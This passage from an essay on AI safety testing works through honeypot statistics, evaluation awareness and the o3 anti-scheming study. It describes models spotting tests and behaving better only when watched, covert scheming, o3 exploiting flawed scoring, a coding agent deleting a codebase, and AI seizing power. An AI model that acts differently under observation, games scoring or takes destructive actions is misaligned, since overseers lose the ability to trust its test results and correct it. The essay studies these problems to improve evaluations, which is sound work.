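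The argument also holds if a model recognises a moderate share of honeypots. Suppose an opportunistic assistant never takes bait that it recognises, fails to recognise one honeypot in five, and takes the bait in 10% of those. It then takes the bait in 2% of all honeypots. If the outcomes are independent, 149 honeypots give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it fails to recognise only one in 1,000, the developer needs about 30,000 for the same chance. But if all the honeypots share a clue that the assistant always notices, no number is enough. A varied set of scenarios from several sources is therefore more useful than a larger number of variations on the same story.

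The developer's response to a failure matters just as much. In the earlier example, the assistant misbehaved in 2.8% of test cases. Training that penalises those cases may make the assistant honest everywhere, or only better at recognising tests. If it learns to recognise 99% of test cases instead of 80%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls to 1.09%, but the rate in cases it takes for real stays at 10%.

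Something like this may have affected o3 in the 2025 scheming study. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained it to reason about rules against scheming, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness.

The share of the improvement that a doubling of awareness could explain depends on where awareness started. If o3 never acted covertly when it suspected a test, a rise in awareness from 20% to 40% would have reduced the measured rate of covert action only from 13% to about 10%. A rise from 49% to 98% would have reduced it to 0.5%, which is almost the whole improvement. Nobody can measure unspoken awareness well, so the true contribution of awareness is uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about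 reward* thought that safety training may have worked mostly for the right reasons, but that o3 had partly learned to behave better when it suspected an alignment test. The commenter added that o3 still exploits flawed scoring in real use.

Developers can make the undesirable lesson harder to learn. The assistant can't improve its score by recognising training cases if nothing in them distinguishes them from real use. Nadeau suggests recording the exact inputs that led to real failures, such as a coding agent deleting a developer's codebase, and giving them to the next model. He also suggests training models to behave well on artificial triggers and then searching for new triggers of the same misconduct. Searching for new triggers is a better check than repeating the old tests, provided the developer also checks whether the model has become more likely to recognise tests and keeps some kinds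 of test entirely out of training.

Even so, passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Anthropic based the main case studies in its 2026 follow-up on runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, but says this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. When a model misbehaves in a realistic test, the developer has a concrete failure to investigate, even if the cause turns out to be a tendency to please researchers.

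None of these methods can fully replace the first critical try. A developer can replay a refund conversation because thousands of similar ones have already happened, but no records exist of an AI with a real chance to seize power. Developers have to invent that scenario, and the more capable a model would need to be to succeed, the more carefully it could inspect the scenario for signs of a test. Developers can trust forecasts of common failures because they can compare them with what happens after release, but for a takeover that comparison would come too late.
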